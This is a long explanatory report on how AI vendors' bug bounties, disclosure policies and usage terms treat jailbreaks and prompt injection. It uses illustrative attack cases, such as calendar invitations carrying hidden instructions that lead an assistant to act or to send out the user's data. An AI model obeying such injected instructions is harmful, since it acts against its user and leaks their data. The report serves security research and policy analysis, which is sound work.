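# Testing AI assistants for prompt injection and jailbreaks in one's own session: what vendors' rules permit and forbid

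## Disclosure policies, prompt injection and jailbreaks: the background

A disclosure policy is a company's published rules for outsiders who look for security flaws in its systems and want to report them. It states which systems people may test, how they may test them and where to send what they find. A bug bounty is a programme under which the company also pays for reports that meet its conditions. Companies first wrote both for websites, apps and servers, before AI assistants existed. The makers of AI assistants have since had to decide how far the same rules suit a newer kind of tester, who uses their own account to try to talk the assistant into misbehaving.

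Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, looked for published reporting channels at 264 companies that build AI products. They classed a document as a bounty if it offered money, a disclosure policy if it set out scope and rules without money, and a bare security contact if it was little more than an email address. About 40% of the companies ran a bounty, 16% had an unpaid policy, and the researchers found no reporting channel for 36%. Only 18% mentioned AI in these documents, which is low for companies whose product is AI. However, the study's record of policy changes stops in August 2025, and several of the largest companies have rewritten their rules since.

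### Who reads a report, and what scope means

A report often goes first to a platform that runs bounties for other companies. OpenAI (2023) chose Bugcrowd to handle submissions and rewards for its first bounty, while Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, uses a competitor, HackerOne. Somebody then has to triage the report by judging how serious it is and who should deal with it. OpenAI (2026) assigns this to a safety team and a security team, which may pass a report from one programme to the other. At Google, the bounty staff try to reproduce the problem before they hand it to the team that owns the product, according to *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* (Brown and Jaycox, 2024).

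These readers want a proof of concept, the smallest demonstration that shows a flaw is real. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports OpenAI's view that a reliable one isolates the bug, shows when an attacker could exploit it and demonstrates the damage that would follow. Readers also need to know exactly which system the tester was using. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and notes that Claude alone comes in several model families, versions and modes, and can be reached through Anthropic's website, its API or other companies' products. Most of the forms ask for little beyond the model's name. The shortest, OpenAI's form on Bugcrowd, has 7 fields, and the longest has 53.

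Scope means the systems and the kinds of flaw that a policy or bounty covers. A tester has to check both, because a product can be in scope while a particular flaw in it is not. Google (2023) published a table of criteria for its AI products that lists four kinds of attack using a prompt, the text a user gives a model. Three were in scope, but getting a product to generate forbidden or false content "in your own session" was not. Longpre and colleagues found that even with a table like this one, working out what a company accepts takes careful reading, and the answer often remains ambiguous.

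### Sessions, jailbreaks and injected instructions

A session is one user's signed-in use of an assistant, including the conversation, files and connected accounts that the user can reach. If someone opens a chatbot, uploads a packing list and links their calendar, their session includes the chat, the list and the calendar. It does not include other people's chats or calendars.

A jailbreak is input that gets a model to produce what its safety training or filters should make it refuse. A mild example is coaxing a chatbot trained to be polite into using a rude word, and OpenAI lists rude language among its examples of jailbreaks it will not reward. A universal jailbreak is a single one that works across many forbidden questions. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) challenged participants to find one prompt that would get answers to all ten of its biological and chemical safety questions.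 Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* defines the term similarly, as a general technique that reliably draws out forbidden answers whatever the question.

Direct prompt injection is similar to jailbreaking, and people often use the two terms loosely. In a direct injection, the user types instructions that override the developer's. Suppose a shop sets up a chatbot with the instruction to answer customers in plain, businesslike English, and a customer gets it to talk like a pirate. The customer has overridden the shop's instruction but hasn't bypassed any safety training, since presumably nobody trained the model to refuse pirate talk.

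In indirect prompt injection, someone other than the user puts instructions in a web page, email or file that the assistant reads while working for the user. OpenAI calls this "third party prompt injection". For example, a prankster might send a calendar invitation with an instruction in its description for any assistant to switch on the lamp. When the recipient asks their assistant what is on tomorrow, the assistant reads the invitation and the lamp comes on. The recipient may never see the line that caused it. OODA Loop's *Google's AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* mentions a real case much like this, an earlier flaw in which a poisoned Google Calendar event could open smart shutters and turn off the lights.

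The lamp comes on only if the assistant is an agent, meaning that it can act, for example by browsing, sending email or running code. An agent with access to email could do more harm. The usual worry is exfiltration, which means moving data to someone not entitled to it. In a harmless version, the invitation would cause the assistant to email its owner's shopping list to the prankster. A tester can demonstrate this without involving a stranger by using two test accounts, which the tester owns and uses only for testing. One account sends the invitation and the other stands in for the victim.

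Labels such as "prompt injection" and "jailbreak" are a poor guide to which reports a company will accept. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that Google's programme of October 2025 excludes prompt injections, jailbreaks and "alignment issues". According to the same article, Google does accept attacks that modify a victim's account or leak sensitive information without the user's approval, and an indirect prompt injection can do either. This suggests that Google excludes injections that only produce odd content and accepts those that harm another person. Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* draws this distinction more explicitly. Injecting text into a prompt counts as a vulnerability only when the text substantially changes what the model does. Microsoft treats the case as out of scope if only the attacker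 sees the changed response, and assigns a higher severity if other users see it or if it feeds into decisions about them.

### Why rules written for ordinary software fit badly

Flaws in a language model are harder to reproduce, agree on and fix than a flaw such as a login page that accepts any password. With the login page, an engineer can repeat the reporter's steps and see the same result, nobody disputes that the page should have rejected the password, and correcting the code removes the flaw.

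Repeating the result is difficult because a model picks its words partly by chance, so the same input can produce different answers. Closely related models also respond differently, and a flaw may disappear and return as the company adjusts a model. Brown and Jaycox describe staff who have a well-written report and a clear video but still cannot reproduce the behaviour. These staff cannot tell whether they are doing something wrong, the report is mistaken, or the behaviour happens only about once in a hundred tries.

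Rare failures can take many tries to reproduce. If a behaviour occurs with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a flaw that appears once in a hundred tries, twenty tries give about an 18% chance of seeing it, and reaching 95% takes about 300. For a flaw that appears half the time, five tries give a 97% chance. OpenAI requires a third-party prompt injection to work at least 50% of the time to qualify for its safety bounty. This threshold makes triage manageable, but it excludes some rarer failures that an attacker with enough potential victims could still use.

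Users give a model its input in ordinary language, and developers write much of its configuration that way too. Brown and Jaycox observe that this makes it harder to say what is a valid bug. The shop's chatbot had an instruction to be businesslike, and whether one "ahoy" breaks that instruction is a matter of taste. Microsoft's test is also open to interpretation, since two reasonable people can apply the word "substantially" differently. Its two examples are easy cases at opposite ends of the range. Slipping irrelevant information into a prompt does not count, but making the model perform a completely different task does.

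The third difficulty is repair. Blocking one wording may leave many others working, and Brown and Jaycox acknowledge that the number of possible jailbreaks for a given model may be infinite. OpenAI's first bounty rules, quoted in TechTarget's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program with Bugcrowd*, similarly said that safety issues in models are not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". Google already had a term for problems of this sort. Its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* distinguish a security vulnerability, which is a loophole that requires a fix, from an abuse risk, which often comes with the feature itself, so Google keeps the feature and adds protections around it.

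Piao and colleagues describe an opposing view, on which the mechanism hardly matters. If a command leaks another customer's data, the company has a vulnerability, whether the command exploited a database or a language model. Their counts suggest that many companies think this way. Where a policy described an AI flaw by the security goal it violates, such as unauthorised access to data, the company accepted it in 91% of cases. Prompt injection was eligible in 10 of the 14 instances they recorded and jailbreaking in 3 of 11. The numbers are small, but the drop from 91% to 3 in 11 is steep. Google's experience points the same way. In the first year of its AI rewards it received over 140 reports on generative AI, and about one in six led a product team to make a change, roughly the rate Brown and Jaycox give for Google's bounties as a whole. Existing disclosure programmes can evidently handle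 reports about AI, but they have trouble with jailbreaks that affect only the person typing.

### How the rules developed

Piao and colleagues trace the first mention of AI in a disclosure policy to December 2018, when the travel site Tripadvisor excluded its AI product, and the first acceptance of prompt injection to the software company Asana in 2020. The large model makers followed after ChatGPT's release. OpenAI launched its bug bounty in April 2023, with rewards from $200 to $20,000. BetaNews' *OpenAI launches bug bounty program to help boost ChatGPT security* reproduces the list of exclusions, which begins with jailbreaks. Microsoft published its severity classification for AI that August, and Google published its criteria in October. Dedicated programmes came later. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* records that in May 2025 the company replaced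 one jailbreak bounty with another, open by invitation, to test the safeguards on its new model, Claude Opus 4. OpenAI invited applications for its biological jailbreak challenge that July. In October 2025 Google gathered its AI rules into a separate reward programme, which Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) announced in *How we're securing the AI frontier*. OpenAI added a public safety bounty beside its security bounty in March 2026, and in July it turned its biological challenge into a standing private programme. By May 2026 Anthropic (2026) had closed its separate disclosure programme to new reports and was directing reporters to its bug bounty on HackerOne. Pogorelec reports the latest change, OpenAI's increase in security rewards in November 2026.

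### Forbidden, paid, protected

Someone who wants to try a jailbreak or an injection needs to find out whether the company forbids it, whether it would pay for a report, and whether it has promised not to sue the tester or close the tester's account. A promise not to take legal action over research that follows the rules is called a safe harbor. A promise not to suspend the researcher's account for such research is called a technical safe harbor. Companies tend to address these questions in separate documents, and the answer to one does not answer the others.

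A researcher might use their own Google account, for a study, to get the company's assistant to write something its guardrails would normally block, without involving anyone else's data. Google will not pay for this, because it has kept such jailbreaks out of scope since 2023. Whether it forbids them depends on its separate policy on prohibited uses of generative AI, which makes exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific and artistic purposes. Brown and Jaycox explain that these exceptions also allow academics and security researchers to report vulnerabilities through the product's feedback buttons. Google therefore appears to tolerate such work if the research is genuine. Brown and Jaycox also write that Google's norms for working with researchers in good faith have not changed. That is reassuring, but it falls short of a promise about lawsuits or accounts, and a careful researcher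 would look for one in writing.

HackerOne deliberately offers the companies on its platform two separate safe harbor templates. One covers research on ordinary systems and is on by default for new programmes. The other covers AI research, including attempts to get round a model's safety measures, and each company decides whether to adopt it. Adopting either one doesn't change the programme's scope, so a company can promise not to sue people who test for jailbreaks and still pay nothing for what they find.

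Payment can differ even within one company. OpenAI's public safety bounty excludes jailbreaks, but its private biological programme pays $50,000 for a universal jailbreak (OpenAI, 2026). Participants in the private programme must apply, be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Even when a type of flaw qualifies for payment, not every way of demonstrating it is safe for the tester. For example, OpenAI rewards reports of hidden text that causes an agent to leak its user's sensitive data, but a tester who demonstrated this on a stranger's files would have trouble meeting HackerOne's definition of good-faith research, which requires testing to be designed to avoid harm to individuals.

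## Why a jailbreak in one's own session usually earns no reward

Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all decline to pay for an ordinary jailbreak, but they word the refusal differently. Google stated its refusal in a 2023 table of criteria, repeated the table later in its abuse rules, and wrote a new exclusion for its separate AI programme in October 2025. Microsoft lists the exclusions for Copilot, its assistant for consumers, in the *Copilot Bounty Program*, which it last revised in April 2026. OpenAI set out its current position when it launched its public safety bounty in March 2026.

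| Rules | What earns no reward | What may still qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Google, 2023 | False or forbidden content that testers produce "in your own session" | Injections that change a victim's account or feed into decisions about victims |
| Google's AI programme, October 2025, as SecurityWeek reports it | Jailbreaks, prompt injections and alignment issues | Attacks that change a victim's account or leak their data |
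| Microsoft, Copilot | Injections with no security impact on anyone but the attacker; attempts to leak the system prompt; content problems | Injections that affect other users' security; other reports case by case |
| OpenAI, safety bounty | Jailbreaks; content-policy bypasses with no demonstrable safety or abuse impact | Flaws with a direct path to user harm and a discrete fix, case by case |

"Alignment issues" is a loose term for a model behaving in ways its makers did not intend. A system prompt is the developer's standing instructions, such as the shop's instruction to its chatbot to be businesslike, which the model receives before the user's first message.

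### Harm to somebody other than the tester

To earn a reward, a flaw generally must harm somebody other than the person who found it. That is usually another user, as the table suggests, but it can also be the company, and a tester can demonstrate some flaws of this kind without a second user. Google's 2023 criteria accepted extraction of a system prompt if the prompt contained sensitive information, and theft of a confidential model's exact architecture or weights (the numbers that training produces). OpenAI rewards outputs that reveal proprietary information related to its models' reasoning, as well as ways of evading an account suspension or getting past its controls on automation.

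Microsoft is stricter than Google about system prompts. It excludes attempts to leak even part of one, with no exception for sensitive contents. The difference probably matters less than it seems, because a tester who found a working password in a prompt, for example, could report that as a different flaw.

Some of the excluded reports describe no flaw. Microsoft lists cases in which the model only simulates running code. A tester asks a chatbot to behave like a computer, the chatbot prints what a computer might print, and the tester believes they have broken into a server. OpenAI's earlier bounty rules had a similar entry. In a 2024 copy on Bugcrowd, OpenAI put the same line in capitals before and after its whole passage on model behaviour, telling readers to stop and not to skim, presumably because many had skimmed it.

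Both Microsoft and OpenAI leave some room for exceptions. Microsoft says the issues on its list "typically" earn no award. It reviews every submission, and a report outside the Copilot rules may still qualify under its general award policy. OpenAI's exception is narrower. The flaw must both open a direct path to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". A jailbreak that produced dangerous instructions might meet the first condition, but OpenAI has long maintained that such problems have no discrete fix. The exception would more naturally cover a flaw such as a software error that switched off a safety filter in one product.

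OpenAI's announcement is not entirely clear on whether jailbreaks are eligible for a reward. It puts jailbreaks out of scope without qualification, but excludes general content-policy bypasses only where they lack demonstrable impact. A tester could take the second statement to mean that a jailbreak with demonstrable impact is eligible. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a 2026 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes a passage from OpenAI's bounty page that supports the stricter reading. In that passage, OpenAI excludes disallowed content because such cases are "complex and not addressable through traditional security fixes".

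Google rewrote its rules partly because they had confused people. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* quotes Google engineering managers Jason Parsons and Zak Bennett admitting that the scope of AI rewards "wasn't always clear". The new rules are still confusing, since TechRadar lists prompt injections among the flaws the programme covers, while SecurityWeek lists them among the exclusions. Both accounts can be right if Google classifies injections by their effects, as its reward categories imply.

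### Google's three reasons

Google has explained its exclusion of jailbreaks more fully than the other two companies. In December 2024 Brown and Jaycox said that Google excludes them because they typically affect only the user's own session, duplicates are hard for it to identify, and there may be infinitely many of them.

Brown and Jaycox argue that a jailbreak's effect on users is hard to assess because it is confined to one session. This mattered because Google's abuse rules at the time set rewards of $100 to $13,337 using a grid of impact and probability. Impact depended on privacy violations, financial loss and other harm to users, and on how many users were at risk. Probability depended on what the attacker needed beforehand and how likely the victim was to notice. A jailbreak that affects only the person who typed the prompt has no victim to assess in this grid.

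This seems right for a chatbot that swears at a user who wanted it to. It is much less convincing for a jailbreak that produces real help with a weapon, because that puts strangers at risk who may never have used the assistant. The session boundary protects other users' files and calendars, but it doesn't protect those strangers. A jailbreak also may not stay in one session, since anyone who reads a working prompt online can paste it into their own.

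Google's 2023 table partly answers this by excluding harmful answers that are already available online, because there the AI product does nothing that other tools could not. Judging harmful answers that are hard to find elsewhere takes specialist knowledge, which the engineers who triage ordinary bugs may not have. That is a reason to choose assessors carefully, but it doesn't show that the harm is too small to merit a reward.

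Google pays only the first person to report a bug, so it must decide whether two reports describe the same one. With ordinary software, engineers can often settle this by finding the faulty code and checking whether one fix resolves both reports. Jailbreaks are harder to compare, because two with no wording in common may exploit the same weakness, and two that look alike may exploit different ones. Google would pay repeatedly for one discovery if it counted every rewording as new, but would turn away people who had found something new if it grouped prompts too broadly.

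A bounty can avoid much of this problem by fixing the target in advance. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak to get answers to all five of its biological safety questions. Each attempt had to start from a clean chat and avoid triggering moderation. Because there was only one main prize, OpenAI could award it without comparing the winner with every other jailbreak. The tradeoff for this simplicity was a very small scope, covering one model in one desktop application.

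Anthropic's programmes test Google's argument more directly, because they paid for novel jailbreaks. According to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for each novel universal jailbreak in 2024 and up to $25,000 in 2025. Someone had to decide which jailbreaks were novel. This was easier than the task Google would face with a public programme, because universal jailbreaks are rarer than ordinary ones and Anthropic limited who could take part. Still, it suggests that duplicates are manageable on a small scale.

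Because the supply of jailbreaks may be infinite, Brown and Jaycox conclude that fully mitigating them "may be completely infeasible". If the supply is infinite and each repair blocks only one prompt, paying for reports achieves very little, because infinitely many jailbreaks remain after each repair and an attacker needs only one.

The argument depends on the assumption that each repair blocks only one prompt. If jailbreaks instead fall into families, and further training on a few examples makes the model resist most of a family, the time needed to find a working prompt could rise from minutes to weeks even if the number of possible prompts remained infinite. Google itself assumes something like this. Kotsovinos and Flynn want people to report content problems through the product's feedback function so that safety teams can use the reports for "long-term, model-wide safety training", which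 would have little point if no repair ever generalised.

The infinite supply of jailbreaks does threaten the budget. Under the old abuse rules, the smallest cash reward was $100. At that rate, 500 accepted jailbreaks would have cost $50,000, about as much as Google paid for all generative AI reports in the first year. The number of reports can also overwhelm a bounty program. *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem* (Garland, 2026) describes how Google froze another of its bounties in October 2026 after a flood of AI-written reports. A public offer of money for any working jailbreak would probably attract more such reports.

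The three reasons therefore make a good case against an open-ended public bounty for jailbreaks, but a weaker one against paying for jailbreaks at all. OpenAI doubled its biological prize to $50,000 and kept the programme running, which suggests that at least one company finds the reports worth buying.

### "Do more": the researchers' objection

Brown and Jaycox summarise what they heard from academics and bug hunters as "do more". These researchers wanted a wider scope and more chances to look for problems in Google's AI products, and had consistently asked the company to include jailbreaks. Many were already finding flaws outside the scope.

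The programme they wanted to widen was small. Google had paid more than $50,000 for about 140 reports from its first year, or roughly $360 per report. About 23 of the reports, or one in six, led to a change, which works out to a little over $2,000 for each change. Brown and Jaycox do not divide the reports by type of flaw, so the one-in-six rate can't show whether jailbreak reports would be more or less useful than the rest.

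Google replied to the objection that it could not promise to change the scope, but that it knew of the interest and would keep reassessing. In the meantime, it planned to give grants to selected researchers to study jailbreaks and some other excluded flaws. It hoped to learn how to classify a jailbreak's impact and recognise duplicates. So in 2024 Google was treating two of its three reasons for excluding jailbreaks as research problems it might solve.

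By October 2025 Google had taken a firmer position, saying in a statement quoted by SecurityWeek that it did not believe a reward programme was "the right format for addressing content-related issues". Kotsovinos and Flynn give a practical argument. The feedback function inside a product records the model's version and the user's context, which safety staff need to diagnose what happened, and an emailed description may lack both. This is a good reason to prefer reports made through the feedback function, but it has no bearing on whether Google should pay for them, since a company could still reward the best ones.

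Google spent more on AI flaws in the meantime, mostly through invitations. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* describes a live AI hacking event in Tokyo in April 2025 that produced more than 70 reports and over $400,000 in rewards, or about $5,700 per report. Six months later, Google put its total payments for AI-related flaws at over $430,000. If both figures count the same kinds of reward, one event for invited researchers accounts for nearly all the money. Researchers who had asked for more opportunities got them if Google invited them, but jailbreaks stayed outside the public scope.

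*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* makes a stronger version of this objection, based on the worst outcomes, such as a model substantially helping someone build a biological weapon. Internal testing will miss some weaknesses, and a terrorist group would need only one successful jailbreak. The essay proposes that every large AI company pay at least for jailbreaks that give substantial help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also suggests that companies publish examples of accepted and rejected reports, and use a language model to grade submissions where human graders would cost too much.

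It observes that people already look for jailbreaks for fun and post them on social media, which can support arguments for or against paying rewards. A company might conclude that it doesn't need to pay for what people produce for free. But potential attackers can see a social media post as soon as the company can, and a reward would give the finder a reason to report privately first.

The essay's author acknowledges that the evidence is limited. The essay counts only six rewarded reports in OpenAI's safety programme and gives the recent average payment as $250, the programme's minimum. There may be so few rewards because few people know of the programme, or because OpenAI interprets its rules narrowly to save money, but the author thinks the most likely reason is that OpenAI's systems are already mostly robust. The essay dates the programme to July 2025, but OpenAI announced the public version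 in March 2026, so the six rewards may represent a few months' work rather than most of a year's. The author also allows that such bounties may make a negligible difference, and asks companies to study the question internally.

OpenAI has since widened the gap between its rewards for security flaws and for jailbreaks. It raised its security rewards in November 2026, and the midpoints of its ranges for medium, high and critical findings more than quadrupled on average, Pogorelec reports. A critical flaw in ChatGPT can now earn a base reward of up to $30,000, and an exceptional one up to $100,000. Pogorelec doesn't mention any change for jailbreaks.

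### How common the exclusion is

Three companies are too few to show what the whole industry does. The broadest evidence comes from the survey by Piao and colleagues, which they released in 2025 as *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* and revised and retitled in January 2026.

The researchers chose companies from product lists in nine AI categories by Gartner, a market-research firm, to avoid relying on companies' own claims to be in the AI business. After merging duplicates, they had 264 companies. They then searched bounty platforms, the wider web, and the standard file in which websites publish security contacts. They found 168 policy documents, and found no reporting channel for the other 96 companies.

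Next they looked for any mention of AI in the documents, found it at 48 companies, and divided the relevant text into 422 passages, each with one main idea. Two of the researchers labelled the same random sample of 100 passages independently. To measure their agreement they used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of passages on which the two researchers agreed, and pₑ is the share on which they would have agreed by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. Their kappa was 0.816. If they would have agreed on 20% of the passages by chance, they actually agreed on about 85%. One researcher then labelled the remaining passages alone, so the check is better evidence for the labelling scheme than for each later label.

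The new version keeps the first version's headline results, but their denominators differ widely. The percentage of companies with no reporting channel and the percentage that mention AI are both out of all 264 companies. The 71% acceptance rate for prompt injection is based on only 14 mentions, and the 27% rate for jailbreaks on only 11. If one company changed its policy, the prompt injection rate would move by about 7 percentage points and the jailbreak rate by about 9. Of all 264 companies, fewer than 4% expressly accept prompt injection and about 1% expressly accept jailbreaks.

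The new version also gives inconsistent figures for some other acceptance rates. It lists the rate for hallucinations, meaning false statements that a model presents as fact, as both 17% and 14%, and the rate for harmful or insecure output as both 45% and 42%. The underlying counts are 1 out of 7 and 10 out of 22, which work out to 14% and 45%.

Most companies have not addressed the question. Piao and colleagues class 115 of the 264 as "silent" because their policies do not discuss AI. That does not mean these companies refuse to deal with AI flaws. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, does not mention them in its policy but has fixed a prompt injection flaw that let an attacker run code. Another 103 companies are classed as "restrictive", which makes them sound more hostile than they are, since 96 have no reporting channel for any kind of flaw and only seven explicitly refuse reports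 about AI.

That leaves 46 "proactive" companies, including Google, Microsoft and Anthropic. The group also includes OpenAI and GitHub, which were classed as sending AI issues to a separate, unpaid channel. OpenAI's public safety bounty now pays for some of these issues. Even the most welcoming companies exclude particular flaws, so a tester can learn little about jailbreaks from the "proactive" label.

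Among the surveyed companies that explained in their policies why they excluded AI flaws, the most common reason was a lack of demonstrable impact, which is also Google's first reason. Eight companies cited it, seven described the behaviour as expected, five said the flaw could not be reproduced consistently, four considered the risk low, and only two said they could not patch it. Duplicates were not among the main reasons. These explanations cover AI flaws in general, not only jailbreaks.

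The reason companies exclude jailbreaks is also not that they consider AI flaws in general to be worth little. Piao and colleagues found 33 bounties with public reward information for AI flaws. Twenty used the same scale as for other software, nine paid more than for most conventional flaws of similar severity, and four paid less.

### Policies, incidents and research

Whether the exclusions leave out something important depends partly on what goes wrong in practice. Piao and colleagues compared the policies with the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures and harms. Of its 1,130 incidents up to December 2024, the new version of the survey links 319 to companies that mention AI in their policies. Content problems made up 41% of these (26% discrimination and toxic content, 15% misinformation), yet only 5% of the surveyed companies accept reports about them. Some companies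 give a good deal of attention to model theft and to adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered to make a model err, but each accounted for less than a tenth of reported incidents.

Two weaknesses in this comparison limit its support for the researchers who want a wider scope. The database relies heavily on news coverage and public submissions, so it will contain many embarrassing chatbot answers and few security flaws that a company fixed quietly. Many content failures also involve no attack. A false answer to an innocent question can count as an incident, but a bounty for jailbreaks would not have uncovered it. The survey does not report how many of the incidents began with a jailbreak, which is the number that would matter most here.

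Disclosure policies resemble academic security research more closely. Piao and colleagues examined papers from four leading security conferences between 2020 and 2024 and found a similar concentration on technical attacks. Companies often took years to cover attacks that researchers had already published. In 2016, researchers published the first attack that copied a model by querying it, but no company put such attacks expressly in scope until Google and Microsoft did in 2023. The delay was much shorter for prompt injection, as academics were studying related attacks on language models in 2019 and Asana accepted reports the following year. The sample of papers favours technical subjects, however, because Piao and colleagues left out conferences where work on discrimination or psychological harm is more likely to appear.

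Piao and colleagues recommend that companies at least track content problems through dedicated reporting channels and share enough data for outsiders to study the harm and help decide the threshold for action. They do not conclude that companies should start paying for reports of these problems.

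## Unpaid or forbidden: how to read an exclusion

A company may decline to pay for an ordinary jailbreak without forbidding people to try one. "Out of scope" can mean that the company won't pay for a report, that it hasn't authorised the testing, or both. Bounty rules often leave this unclear, but the answer is usually in the terms of service or the usage policy that people accept when they open an account.

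Anthropic's bounty rules of May 2026 use the label "excluded from rewards" both for findings that are only unpaid and for activities that are also forbidden. The twelve kinds of finding on the list include a missing security setting on a cookie, a small file that a website stores in the user's browser, and a denial-of-service attack, which overloads a system until it stops working. Further down the page, Anthropic tells researchers not to carry out denial-of-service attacks, but it has no rule against noticing a badly set cookie.

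OpenAI's older bounty rules treated excluded systems differently from excluded flaws. In the 2024 copy on Bugcrowd, OpenAI told testers to stay away from systems that were out of scope. Jailbreaks were also out of scope, but OpenAI promised safe harbor for "model issues research" that followed its rules, and said the bounty rules took precedence over any conflicting agreement. So a tester could expect no payment for a jailbreak but still have OpenAI's protection while looking for one. OpenAI has since reorganised its bounties, so testers should check that the promise still stands.

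An exclusion can also concern something other than payment or permission. Security researchers refer to known flaws by their numbers in a public catalogue called CVE. OpenAI's policy on assigning these numbers puts jailbreaks out of scope but encourages people to report them through other channels. This exclusion means only that a jailbreak gets no CVE number.

A bounty usually provides both a reward and authorisation for testing that the company's other rules might prohibit. An exclusion generally removes only these. If no other rule prohibits the excluded test, the tester loses only the reward. If the usage policy prohibits the test without the company's authorisation, that prohibition still applies.

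### The clauses on bypassing safeguards

*Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) explains that developers list the kinds of content users may not generate and reserve the right to punish violations, for example by limiting queries or banning accounts. Developers often also train the model to refuse requests for that content. A jailbreak can therefore violate a usage policy through the content it produces or by bypassing the refusal. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic bans rude words as such, so a jailbreak that produces nothing worse violates a company's policy only if the policy bans the bypass itself.

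OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), which took effect on 20 November, prohibit "circumventing our safeguards" and "unsolicited safety testing". Both phrases appear in a list that also includes weapons development and real money gambling, and OpenAI defines neither. The ban on unsolicited testing is at least a year old, since it was already in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025).

The word "unsolicited" leaves room for some testing, because OpenAI solicits a good deal of it. *Safety best practices* recommends that developers "red-team" their own applications, or attack them to find weaknesses. A shop that tries to make its own chatbot talk like a pirate is following this advice. A ChatGPT subscriber who tries jailbreaks out of curiosity has not been invited to test in this way. OpenAI does ask people to report jailbreaks, but a request for reports is weaker than a request for tests. The ban on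 circumventing safeguards also applies to solicited testing.

OpenAI has no general exception for research, but it may grant "specific partners" exceptions case by case, sometimes with written terms. Each exception covers only the approved use. The policies allow "research" and "model evaluation and benchmarking" in a passage about training rival models, within the limits set there. Reading that passage as permission to jailbreak would be a stretch. OpenAI's services agreement also prohibits business customers from bypassing "protective measures or safety mitigations".

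Someone who wants authorisation may be sent from page to page without finding out how to get it. An OpenAI help page refers them to the company's disclosure policy for how to request it. That policy refers them to the bug bounty page for the detailed rules, and the bounty excludes jailbreaks.

OpenAI also pays for some results that its usage policies forbid people to pursue. The policies prohibit attempts to extract a model's "protected reasoning" by circumventing safeguards, yet OpenAI rewards reports of outputs that reveal proprietary information related to reasoning. The most sensible reading is that the bounty gives permission to testers who follow its terms, which makes the two rules compatible. On that reading, testers may lack permission, as well as payment, for work the bounty excludes.

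Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, users may not "intentionally bypass or interfere with capabilities, restrictions, or guardrails" in its products "without prior authorization from Anthropic". This includes instructing the model to produce harmful outputs, and Anthropic gives "jailbreaking or prompt injection" as examples. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms, gives 12 November 2026 as the current policy's effective date.

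The ban used to be narrower. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) prohibited bypassing restrictions "for the purposes of instructing the model to produce harmful outputs". A tester who only wanted a rude word could argue that the clause did not apply because the word was not harmful. That argument no longer works, because the current version lists producing harmful outputs as just one example of a forbidden bypass, alongside getting around the sign-up process. The tester could still argue that Claude's tendency to avoid swearing is a matter of manners and not a guardrail, since Anthropic doesn't define "guardrail".

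Anthropic's exception for security research applies only to the policy's section on compromising computer systems. It begins "This section does not prohibit" and allows research on systems that the researcher owns, with the owner's authorisation, or within the scope of an authorised bounty or disclosure policy. The ban on jailbreaking is in another section, on abuse of Anthropic's platform, which has no such exception. Extending the exception to jailbreaks would make little difference, because Anthropic owns Claude and its public bounty excludes jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Usage Policy Update*, published in August 2025, likewise supports looking for vulnerabilities "with the system owner's consent".

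A subscriber also agrees to Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), which make the usage policy part of the contract. The terms separately prohibit "bypassing any of our systems or protective measures", without mentioning authorisation or research. The usage policy also prohibits using Claude to circumvent other platforms' guardrails, so a tester who asked Claude for help jailbreaking a rival's chatbot would have to consider both companies' rules.

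### Google's exception for research

Google's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI has an exception for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic work, which depends on the purpose of the work. When researchers asked how this policy relates to the bounty rules, Brown and Jaycox answered that the two are "complementary". Google would still like people to send detailed reports to its bounty site first.

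"Complementary" presumably means that the bounty rules determine what Google pays for and the other policy determines what Google tolerates. OpenAI's 2024 rules stated which document prevailed in a conflict, whereas Brown and Jaycox do not rank Google's documents.

They also say the exception lets people report vulnerabilities through feedback buttons, but do not expressly mention the testing that comes before a report. The permission would be of little use if Google punished researchers for producing what they reported, so it probably covers some testing, though it is hard to tell how much.

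Under an exception based on purpose, a researcher need not wait for approval, but Google may later disagree about the purpose. A linguist studying how assistants refuse requests has a good claim to be doing science. Someone who gets the assistant to swear at a party would have to argue that the purpose was artistic. Anthropic requires both people to get authorisation first.

### How Anthropic rewrote its exclusions

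Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (last updated February 2025) excluded "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models" and content issues with prompts and responses. The policy offered no rewards, so the exclusion could not have been about money.

It could have meant that Anthropic did not want such reports sent to its security team. The list is supposedly a list of vulnerabilities, which supports this reading. But red-teaming is an activity, and excluding an activity sounds more like withholding permission for it. The rest of the document supports the stricter reading, since Anthropic's promise not to take legal action covered only research "in accordance with this Policy". (Whether breaking a company's terms removes such a promise is a separate question.)

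Directly below the list, Anthropic welcomed reports of jailbreaks by email, with enough detail for staff to replicate them. This doesn't contradict the exclusion, because a person can come across a jailbreak during ordinary use, and Anthropic may want to hear about it without wanting people to search for others. The request for detail does create some tension, though. The reporter will often have to repeat the jailbreak to describe it in enough detail, and that begins to look like adversarial testing.

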